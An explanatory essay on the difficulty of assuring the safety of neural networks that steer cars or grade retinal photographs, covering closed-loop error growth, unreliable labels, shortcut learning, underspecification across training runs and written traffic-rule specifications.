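# Why the safety of neural networks in car steering and medical diagnosis is hard to assure

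## The two kinds of network and what safety assurance asks of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A computer sets the weights by running the function on examples, comparing the results with the ones people wanted, and adjusting the weights until the two are close. Engineers use neural networks for tasks they cannot write rules for, usually ones that involve interpreting images. A person can tell where the lane runs on a road half covered in snow, or that a retina looks diseased, without being able to say exactly how.

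Neural networks that steer cars or diagnose patients put people at risk of injury fairly directly. A steering network maps camera images to a steering command, and engineers call it end-to-end when no hand-written stage lies between the two. A diagnostic network maps a medical image or a patient's record to a diagnosis or a risk score. Anyone who puts either into service owes other people some safety assurance, meaning justified confidence, open to inspection by others, that the system's risk is acceptable in its stated use. Much of the difficulty comes from how people make these networks, so this section examines one of each, both from 2016.

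### A network that steers

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA described a network that steered a car on public roads in New Jersey. They called their system DAVE-2, and NVIDIA soon renamed it PilotNet.

The input is a picture from one camera behind the windshield, cropped and shrunk to 200 by 66 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 39,600 numbers. The output is a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The network uses 1/r because r is infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns to right turns. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives an output of 0.02.

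The layers lie between the two. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and consists of many small units that work alike. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. For this function, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), in its networks of PilotNet's class. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a unit has weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, so it outputs 1.0. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.5, so it outputs 0.

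That kink at zero keeps a stack of layers from reducing to one big weighted sum. The network instead contains a huge number of different weighted sums, and the image determines which units sit at zero and therefore which sum applies.

PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones, including the output layer. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, five by five or three by three, across the whole image, so it can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every number from the layer before. The network has about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. The designers meant the convolutional layers to detect features of the road and the later layers to act as the controller, but they concede that training all the layers together leaves no clear boundary between the two functions.

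By late March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of people driving in sun, rain, fog and snow as training data, with the driver's steering logged against the video. To train the network, the computer runs it on a recorded frame, subtracts the driver's steering value from the network's, and squares the difference. It then uses an efficient method called backpropagation to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this squared error, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower it.

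Suppose a network has a single weight w and its output is w × x, with w = 1, x = 2 and a desired output of 3. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2(wx − 3)x = −4, so increasing w reduces the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises w to 1.2 and the output to 2.4, and the squared error falls to 0.36. PilotNet's training repeatedly adjusts all 250,000 weights in the same way across the recorded frames. Nobody labelled lane markings or kerbs, yet when Bojarski and colleagues looked at the first two layers' outputs for a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road showed up clearly.

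Recordings of good driving are not enough to train a steering network. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings hold few examples of a car returning after it has strayed, and a network trained on them alone lets the car drift slowly off the road. The team therefore added images that showed the car shifted sideways or pointing the wrong way, some from two extra cameras and the rest made by warping existing images. They paired each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the network that was trained on shifted images but not rotated ones. It drove a small robot a few tens of metres along a path before the robot wandered off, and NVIDIA's group fixed the problem by adding rotated images.

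On a typical drive from the team's office to a nearby town, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a takeover. If each takeover took six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, 98% means one takeover every five minutes. That is remarkable for 72 hours of data, but the car is still nowhere near ready to drive unsupervised.

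### A network that grades retinas

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors screen for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, by photographing the back of the eye. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained at Google to read these photographs. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the eye has referable disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy or macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Doctors check patients once a year until retinopathy becomes moderate, then follow them more closely.

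This network is trained on the same principle as PilotNet, but on a bigger scale. It has 22 million weights, nearly ninety times as many as PilotNet, and its design (Inception-v3) came from general image recognition. It learned from the grades that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees gave to 128,175 images, whereas PilotNet learned from a driver's steering. Each image received three to seven grades. The team trained ten such networks on the same data and averaged their outputs.

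A probability is not yet a decision about a patient. Somebody has to pick a threshold above which the patient goes to a specialist, and two numbers describe what a threshold does. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Gulshan and colleagues reported both for two thresholds. Their larger test set held 8,788 images of good enough quality to grade, of which 683 showed referable disease by the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists. Applying the reported percentages to those images gives, to the nearest whole image:

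| Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased images flagged | Diseased images missed | Other images flagged | Other images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% | 617 | 66 | 154 | 7,951 |
| High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% | 666 | 17 | 535 | 7,570 |

("Other" includes 842 images with mild retinopathy, which does not count as referable.) Moving the threshold finds 49 more diseased eyes but also sends 381 more photographs to a specialist unnecessarily. These come from slightly fewer than 381 people, since most patients contributed two images. Four in five flags are correct at the first threshold, but only a little over half are at the second. The network's weights are the same in both rows. Which row is safer depends on how many specialists there are and how much harm a missed case does, and training can't settle either question.

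Performance has held up reasonably well elsewhere. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested an algorithm of this type on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.97, against 0.74 for the human graders, and a slightly lower specificity (0.96 against 0.98).

### What has followed

Very few driving systems now output only a steering value. By 2020 PilotNet produced a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next stretch of road, and a separate controller turned that path into steering. With one front camera and no maps, it averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what came next. One early fix was to give the network the route as well as the camera image, because the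 right steering at a junction depends on where the car is going. Later systems use one jointly trained network to detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path. The newest add language, and some generate written reasoning before they output a trajectory. Engineers still call all of these systems end-to-end, although the term covers much more than it did in 2016. Some cars with learned driving software need a driver who watches and is ready to take over, while some robotaxis run with nobody at the wheel.

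The older, simpler kind of network is still useful for studying safety because it is small enough to analyse. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues used a network of PilotNet's class as the teacher for even smaller steering networks, which they then examined mathematically.

In medicine, the best public count comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale and lists those that use AI. The list last changed on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New*, the FDA device centre's update log. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counts 1,614 entries in that version, and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives a matching round figure. About three quarters are for radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*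 (2026), a press release on a peer-reviewed study, reports 1,094 radiology devices among the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025 (76.5%). IntuitionLabs assigns 135 of the 181 entries dated 2026 to radiology (75%).

The FDA has said that it does not intend the list to be exhaustive. The list also covers all kinds of machine learning, so some entries are not neural networks, and an authorisation does not show how many hospitals use the device.

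### What assurance has to cover

Safety assurance, as defined above, depends on a stated use. For a driving system, this is the operational design domain: the roads, weather and speeds for which engineers intend the system. For a medical device, it is the intended use, which might name the patients, the disease and the type of camera. A claim of safety means little without one or the other. NVIDIA's group learned this in Las Vegas, where it tuned PilotNet for a public demonstration on a closed course during a rainy week, and the driving got worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track, a change a human driver would hardly have noticed, the car stopped keeping to its lanes and the team had to retrain the network on the spot.

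Within a stated use, engineers separate two checks whose names sound nearly alike. Verification checks a system against its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check against. Validation checks that the specified system meets the real need. Ghalan and colleagues work with a specification of the first sort for lane keeping. Their simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and their car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side, so the centre of the car must never stray further than that from the centre of the lane. One can verify a steering network against that. But a car could satisfy it perfectly while driving into a cyclist who happens to be in the lane, and discovering that the requirement was the wrong one, or only part of the right one, is the work of validation. (For most of what people want from either kind of network, no written specification exists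 to verify against.)

Medical and machine-learning papers use "validation" to mean a test on new images. Gulshan's team validated its network in that sense and said that further research, which engineers would call validation, was needed to determine whether using the network improves patients' care and outcomes.

The two kinds of network differ most in what happens after an output. PilotNet ran at 30 frames a second, and each steering command changed where the car was, and so changed the next picture. Engineers call this operating in a closed loop. Ghalan and colleagues give a formula for what a small error does there. If the steering angle is off by a constant Δδ (in radians) and nothing corrects it, then after T seconds the car has moved sideways by

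y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. Their car has L = 3.005 metres and drives at 20 miles an hour, or 8.94 metres a second. An error of one degree moves it 0.23 metres in the first second and 0.93 metres by the end of the next, so it uses up its 0.668 metres after about 1.7 seconds. At PilotNet's frame rate that is some fifty commands, none of them badly wrong taken singly. At 40 miles an hour the car has half the time.

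The formula also shows why a good average score on recorded images is limited evidence that a car will stay in its lane. A steering network that errs by one degree to the left and one degree to the right on alternate frames has the same mean squared error, the quantity that training minimises, as one that errs by one degree to the right on every frame. The first network makes the car wobble slightly but hold its position in the lane, while the second steers it towards the edge.

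The feedback loop can also correct steering errors. When the car is off-centre, the next picture shows it, and a network trained on such pictures steers the car back. But if an error takes the car into a situation the training data hardly covered, the next output is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues describe how errors then compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. For the same reason, they regard measurements on recorded drives, where the network's output never moves the car, as limited evidence of safety.

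A diagnostic network usually gives one output per patient, and a clinician decides what to do with it. One exception is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, which reports a result without a specialist reading the image. *Diagnostic performance of deep-learning-based screening methods for diabetic retinopathy in primary care*, a meta-analysis, cites a study of it at ten primary-care sites that found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Even with an autonomous system, a wrong result for one patient does not alter the next patient's photograph. So if future patients and their photographs resemble those in a fair sample, the error rate measured on that sample applies to them much more directly than a steering network's error on recorded frames applies to the road.

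The slower pace of diagnosis also lets errors go unnoticed for longer, though. When a car drifts out of its lane, a supervising driver can see it within seconds, but a wrongly cleared patient looks the same as a correctly cleared one. Most guidelines recommend yearly screening for people with no retinopathy or only a mild form, so it may be a year before anyone photographs that eye again.

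## Learning from examples instead of a specification

Programmers usually work from a specification. People who make neural networks mostly work from examples, and a common argument traces much of the difficulty of assuring these networks to that difference:

1. To verify a system, engineers need a specification to check it against.
2. Nobody can define "pedestrian" or "referable disease" in terms of pixels.
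3. Developers therefore use labelled examples in place of a definition.
4. Many different rules fit the same examples.
5. So a good test score does not show which of those rules the network has learned.

Most of this holds up, but the labels are less reliable than the argument implies, and engineers can write down more of a specification than it suggests.

### Definitions that stop short of the pixels

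Verification means checking a system against a specification. Current certification regimes require that specification to be correct and complete before the system goes into operation, according to Rueß and Burton's white paper *Safe AI* (2022). Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers can sometimes make conventional software or hardware extremely reliable because they have requirements to work from. They think learned models are unlikely to reach that reliability because they lack specifications and come out of a complicated learning process. They add that established standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, concentrate on hazards from malfunctions. A steering network that has learned the wrong rule can cause a hazard even though no part of it has malfunctioned.

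Doctors have a definition of referable retinopathy. On the usual clinical scale, retinopathy is mild if the only signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, and at least moderate if there is anything more. This is precise enough to teach to a student, but it refers to microaneurysms, while a computer receives the photograph as numbers. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages both appear in photographs as small red dots, and their colour and size vary with the camera and the patient's eye.

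"Pedestrian" has the same problem. The definition "a person on foot" is adequate for legal purposes, but PilotNet receives a picture as 39,600 numbers. If each can take 256 values, as in an ordinary digital image, the number of possible pictures has more than 95,000 digits. Nobody can write down a formula that picks out the pictures containing a pedestrian, including those where only a leg shows from behind a parked van.

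Driving has a second gap, because even if a car could recognise everything on the road, somebody would still have to specify what it should do in each situation. Rueß and Burton call the road an open context, meaning an environment that changes over time and that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. They separate this from the problems of neural networks, since a hand-written driving program would face it too.

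### What the labels are worth

Developers get around the missing definition by collecting examples, under a slogan that Bensalem and colleagues quote: "data is the new specification". They also give the mathematics behind it. Suppose there is a function f that assigns the correct label to every possible input x, and let O(x) be the probability that x turns up in use. The network's generalisation error is then

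G = Σ O(x) · e(x)

where e(x) is 1 if the network's output for x differs from f(x) and 0 if it matches. G is simply the probability that the network gets the next input wrong. It's a perfectly good target, but nobody can compute it directly. Developers know f only through labels that people gave to a sample of inputs, and they know O only as far as that sample resembles real use.

For many medical images it isn't clear that f exists, because two competent doctors can grade the same photograph differently. Researchers therefore set up a reference standard, a stated procedure whose result they treat as the truth. In Gulshan's larger test set it was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists. In other studies it may be a laboratory test, or software that searches radiologists' reports for a diagnosis.

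Trained people's judgments can differ greatly from a reference standard. In the Thai screening study, human graders working in a national programme missed about a quarter of the cases that the study counted as diseased. A network trained on their decisions would probably have learned to miss disease in many of the same eyes.

Majority votes remove careless mistakes, but they help much less with images that doctors disagree about. Suppose 60% of ophthalmologists would call a photograph referable and 40% would not. A panel of seven, voting independently, would call it referable about 71% of the time. Two such panels would therefore disagree 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 41% of the time, only slightly less than the 48% for two single doctors.

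Contested labels also limit how well a network can score. If doctors all agree on 90 of 100 test images and split 70 to 30 on the other ten, a network that always gives the more popular answer will match a randomly chosen doctor on 97 images on average (90 + 7), and no network can do better. Bensalem and colleagues call the remaining 3% the Bayes error. Training can't reduce it, although more careful data collection sometimes can.

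Labels can also mean different things in different places. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, their software labelled an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two systems were stricter. A network trained on the combined data has to fit two definitions of pneumonia, and the one that applies depends on the patient's hospital.

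Steering labels don't need grading, since the label is whatever the driver did. But good drivers disagree too, and averaging their choices can be dangerous. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle in the road on the left (an output of −0.02 in PilotNet's units) and half pass it on the right (+0.02). A network that always goes right has a mean squared error of 0.0008, while one that outputs zero has an error of 0.0004. Training to reduce this error therefore moves the output toward zero, which steers the car straight into the obstacle.

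### Two weights and a metal marker

Even with perfect labels, the examples may not determine a single rule. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, where x₁ is 1 if a lung X-ray shows a cloudy patch and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the film has a certain metal marker in the corner and 0 otherwise. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it should be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. Suppose also that all the sick patients in the data have a cloudy patch and come from a hospital that uses the marker, while all the healthy ones have no patch and come from a hospital that doesn't. Then x₁ and x₂ are equal on every film, and any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score on the training films and on any test films from the same two hospitals with the same pattern.

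The weights that training finds depend on their starting values, which the computer picks at random. Because the two inputs are always equal during training, the slope of the error is the same for both weights, so each training step moves both by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8. For a patient with a cloudy lung and no marker, the first network outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the first flags the patient.

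Researchers use the word "shortcut" for a feature that, like the marker, predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason that matters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "underspecification" for the wider problem that one training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently on other inputs.

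They distinguish this from cases where the wrong feature improves the score. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions that worried them. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show. The best-scoring network therefore has to use the ink, although in real use it should assess the lesion before anyone has drawn on the skin. A developer could forbid the marker in the toy example without lowering the test score, but forbidding the ink would lower it, and the developer would have to accept that or collect different pictures.

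### Asthma, hospitals and COVID-19

The best-known medical case resembles the ink. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retold it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who died, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

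The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment reduced their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them that treatment.

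The researchers in the 1990s inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based method and logistic regression had both learned it, but nobody confirmed this by looking inside the networks. Caruana's group later found the pattern again when they trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients. The earlier researchers knew several ways to repair a network's treatment of asthma, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed repairing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, despite the lower AUC.

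A bigger test set from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care, so the asthma pattern improved the score. This was a failure of validation, in the previous section's terms, because the labels recorded who died under the usual care, while the hospitals needed to know who would die without it.

Zech and colleagues measured shortcuts in images using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

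The 0.931 looks odd even without the Indiana result, because the same network had a lower AUC on each hospital's films alone, 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Knowing which hospital a film comes from helps in the mixture, because Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia films and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the others. Zech's team ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the films, and got an AUC of 0.861. If one draws one pneumonia film and one other film at random, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731, and the ranking is right. In another 25.2% of draws, both films come from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. The total is 0.857, close to the 0.861 the team measured on its test films.

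The team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it recognised 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of a film were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

Mount Sinai and the NIH also differed in their patients and their labels, so the drop in Indiana could have several causes. To isolate one cause, the team drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at about 5%, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each.

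| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the scores on familiar hospitals and in Indiana were practically the same. As the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, the score on familiar hospitals rose and the score in Indiana fell. The rise is much better established than the fall. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so the 95% confidence intervals there are wide and overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for equal rates, 0.552 to 0.730 for the bottom row). Three of the team's five original comparisons, made before it adjusted any rates, showed a significant loss at the outside hospital.

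Something close to the toy example happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive films from publications and websites and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Their networks scored highly on held-out films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. The team tested some other explanations for the drop, but the gap remained with simpler networks and also when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

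Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an output, often picked out the lettered markers that show left and right. So the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. In the pair for which they give numbers, the negative film's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, while the positive film's odds fell by a factor of about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative film's odds by more than the marker swap did. This strongly suggests that the network was relying on the markers, at least on those two films.

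The networks had also learned some real signs of disease, since a second method for finding differences between the two groups of films also altered the cloudiness of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for a minority of the networks' performance. They also showed that an outside test can miss a shortcut. A network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray taken at any hospital. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 both where the network was trained and where it is tested, a network that relies partly on detecting men will do well in both places.

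Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found this gap. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they reported high accuracy on sources the networks had seen and poor accuracy on new ones. Careful data collection seems to help. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to detect particular kinds of shortcut in a dataset. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Detectors for sharpness and contrast can't rule out other kinds of shortcut in those collections.

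### The brake light

Driving has its own source of shortcuts, because a driver's past actions affect what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera also records the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these pictures can learn to brake whenever the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

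Training wouldn't correct this obvious mistake because the rule "brake if the light is on" almost always matches what the driver does. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule then agrees with the driver on 99.9% of frames. It is wrong on only two of the minute's 1,800: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after the driver lets go, when the light is still on. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start of the journey, so the network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes.

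The trouble comes from a hidden common cause. In the classic brake-light example, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. The light and the braking go together in every recording, although the light has no effect on the driver.

The brake light example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with simple control tasks and video games. They trained pairs of otherwise identical networks to imitate an expert player, and gave one network in each pair the expert's previous move as an extra input. In the video games, this move appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks in each pair predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly on recordings held out from training. In Pong, the networks with the extra symbol predicted slightly better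 but played worse. Across the reported tasks, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did.

The paper's closest example to real driving comes from another group's results, which it reproduces, for networks trained to drive in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one without it, with a prediction error (perplexity) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove, the one given the path covered little more than half the distance the other did and needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30. It also had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied so much that this difference alone wouldn't prove much.

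PilotNet looked at one frame at a time, so it had little of this sort to copy. But a single frame doesn't show how quickly the car ahead is getting closer, which a driver needs to know. De Haan's group proposed finding the true causes by intervening, which in the brake-light example would mean switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes. No amount of recorded driving can replace this test, because nobody in the recordings switched the light on by hand. The team's method trains a network to work with any subset of its inputs, then picks the right subset by letting the network act and measuring how well it does, or by asking an expert what to do where the candidates disagree most. The team acknowledges that with real cars it may not be possible to put an expert into the dangerous situations that matter.

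### One recipe, many networks

These cases all involve a flaw in the data that is visible, at least in hindsight. D'Amour's group studied what happens without an obvious flaw. They trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

For diabetic retinopathy, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks from the same general image-recognition network, varying only the random starting point of the final round of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The ten networks had very similar AUCs on ordinary test images, but their AUCs spread out more on images from a fifth type of camera. After allowing for the smaller number of images from that camera (287 against 3,712), the team calculated a probability of 0.007 that chance alone would produce such a difference in spread. Two of the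 networks gave probabilities that were equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the fifth. These results show that the random starting point matters on a new camera, but not how many patients it would affect, because the team reports the spread relative to that on the ordinary test set.

They repeated the exercise with ten networks that classify skin conditions, and compared accuracy across skin types. The evidence there is weaker, and the team calls the results exploratory. The networks' accuracy differed more than chance would easily explain for one of the darker skin types (type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, p = 0.03), but chance could explain the differences for the other types they reported.

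The kidney case, which comes closest to decisions about patients, used hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three designs, and all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood tests. Most patients have these tests routinely in the morning, but patients who worry the staff have extra ones at other hours, so a network can learn to detect the staff's worry from the timing of the tests.

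To check for this, the team shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant. All the networks got worse, but by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in their seed flipped substantially different numbers of decisions, and most of the flips affected different patients or different moments. A network that the team trained without time stamps scored just as well as the others. As in the toy example, a developer can therefore remove the shortcut without lowering the score, once somebody has noticed it.

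A test result therefore applies to the particular set of weights that was tested. If a manufacturer retrains its network, even on the same data with the same program, the result doesn't automatically carry over.

### What a good score does cover

If a network is right 97% of the time on a fair sample of patients, there is some reason not to care whether it looks at lungs or at lettering. D'Amour's group describe an ordinary test as supporting a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source, and a shortcut doesn't break that contract. A network that recognises Mount Sinai films would still score well on a mix of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

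It is hard to ensure that the data a network is used on comes from the same source as the data it was developed on. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and it can occur even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from a single institution. The network's AUC was 0.76 on the first set, from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which overlapped with the first in time but ran on to January 2022.

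Sometimes using the network changes the data. A hospital that acts on the pneumonia predictions changes which asthmatics get intensive care. Skin photographed for a network to judge has not yet been marked with ink. A steering network replaces the driver whose actions produced every recording, so the images it receives differ from the recorded ones from the first bend onwards. In these cases, careful sampling cannot produce a representative test set, because the relevant data do not exist before deployment.

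A shortcut can also work in every hospital and still make a network useless for diagnosis. Zech's team mention networks for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays of the condition show the tube, so a network may learn to look for it. The network would then detect the condition only in patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

Most of these experiments used networks that are now several years old, and larger networks trained on more data might do better. In tests on ordinary photographs, D'Amour's group trained copies of a standard network that differed only in their seed. Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of familiar-looking test photographs and on 50.9% of photographs showing similar objects in unusual settings. For a bigger network with far more preliminary training, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Disagreement on the unusual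 photographs fell by roughly half, but it rose from about twice the rate on familiar-looking ones to nearly three times that rate. More recently, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which presents software for checking X-ray collections before training, describes shortcut learning as a continuing problem that is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and that more data does not necessarily fix. None of these studies measured how often the networks now in clinics and cars rely on shortcuts.

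### Rules that people can write down

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Many people can name things a good driver never does, even though nobody can define good driving. An error rate is also a kind of specification. Bensalem and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to write one for detecting objects in images, although checking it still depends on labels.

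Traffic law is an obvious source of specifications. Engineers can write many traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. A rule for traffic lights might read: always, if the light is red and the car is before the stop line, the car does not cross the line until the light is green. A computer can unambiguously check a recorded drive against this rule, but only once the color of the light is known. A person or program must first find the light in the image, decide whether it applies to the car's lane, and notice if a police officer is waving traffic through despite the red light.

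Minimum-distance rules do the same for collisions. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a well-known set of them in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule for following another car comes from school physics. Assume that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, during which it may even accelerate at a rate a, and then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u, the rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is at least

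d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, d is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

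If the assumptions hold, this is a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the software chooses its actions. It covers running into the car in front, and other rules in the set cover cars alongside, right of way and blocked views. It also assumes that the brakes can deliver b, which they may not on ice. Applying the rule requires measuring the gap and both cars' speeds. If the perception system estimates the front car's speed at 22 metres a second, which is 10% too high, the calculated gap shrinks to 24.1 metres and the car follows more than five metres too close while apparently obeying the rule. If the system misses the front car altogether, it can't apply the rule.

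Rueß and Burton use automated emergency braking to show the general form of such guarantees. Engineers must show that emergency braking, started from any state in a set of known safe states called the safety envelope, keeps the car within that set. Rueß and Burton describe the state by the positions, outlines and movements of the surrounding cars and cyclists, and note that a missed or misclassified object could easily cause an accident.

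An end-to-end steering network doesn't produce a list of cars to which a distance rule could be applied. To use such a rule, an engineer must add a second system that detects cars, usually another neural network trained on examples that people labelled "car". Radar partly avoids this problem because it measures the distance to whatever reflects its signal, without needing a definition of a car. But manhole covers also reflect radar, as Rueß and Burton point out, and braking hard for them is unsafe.

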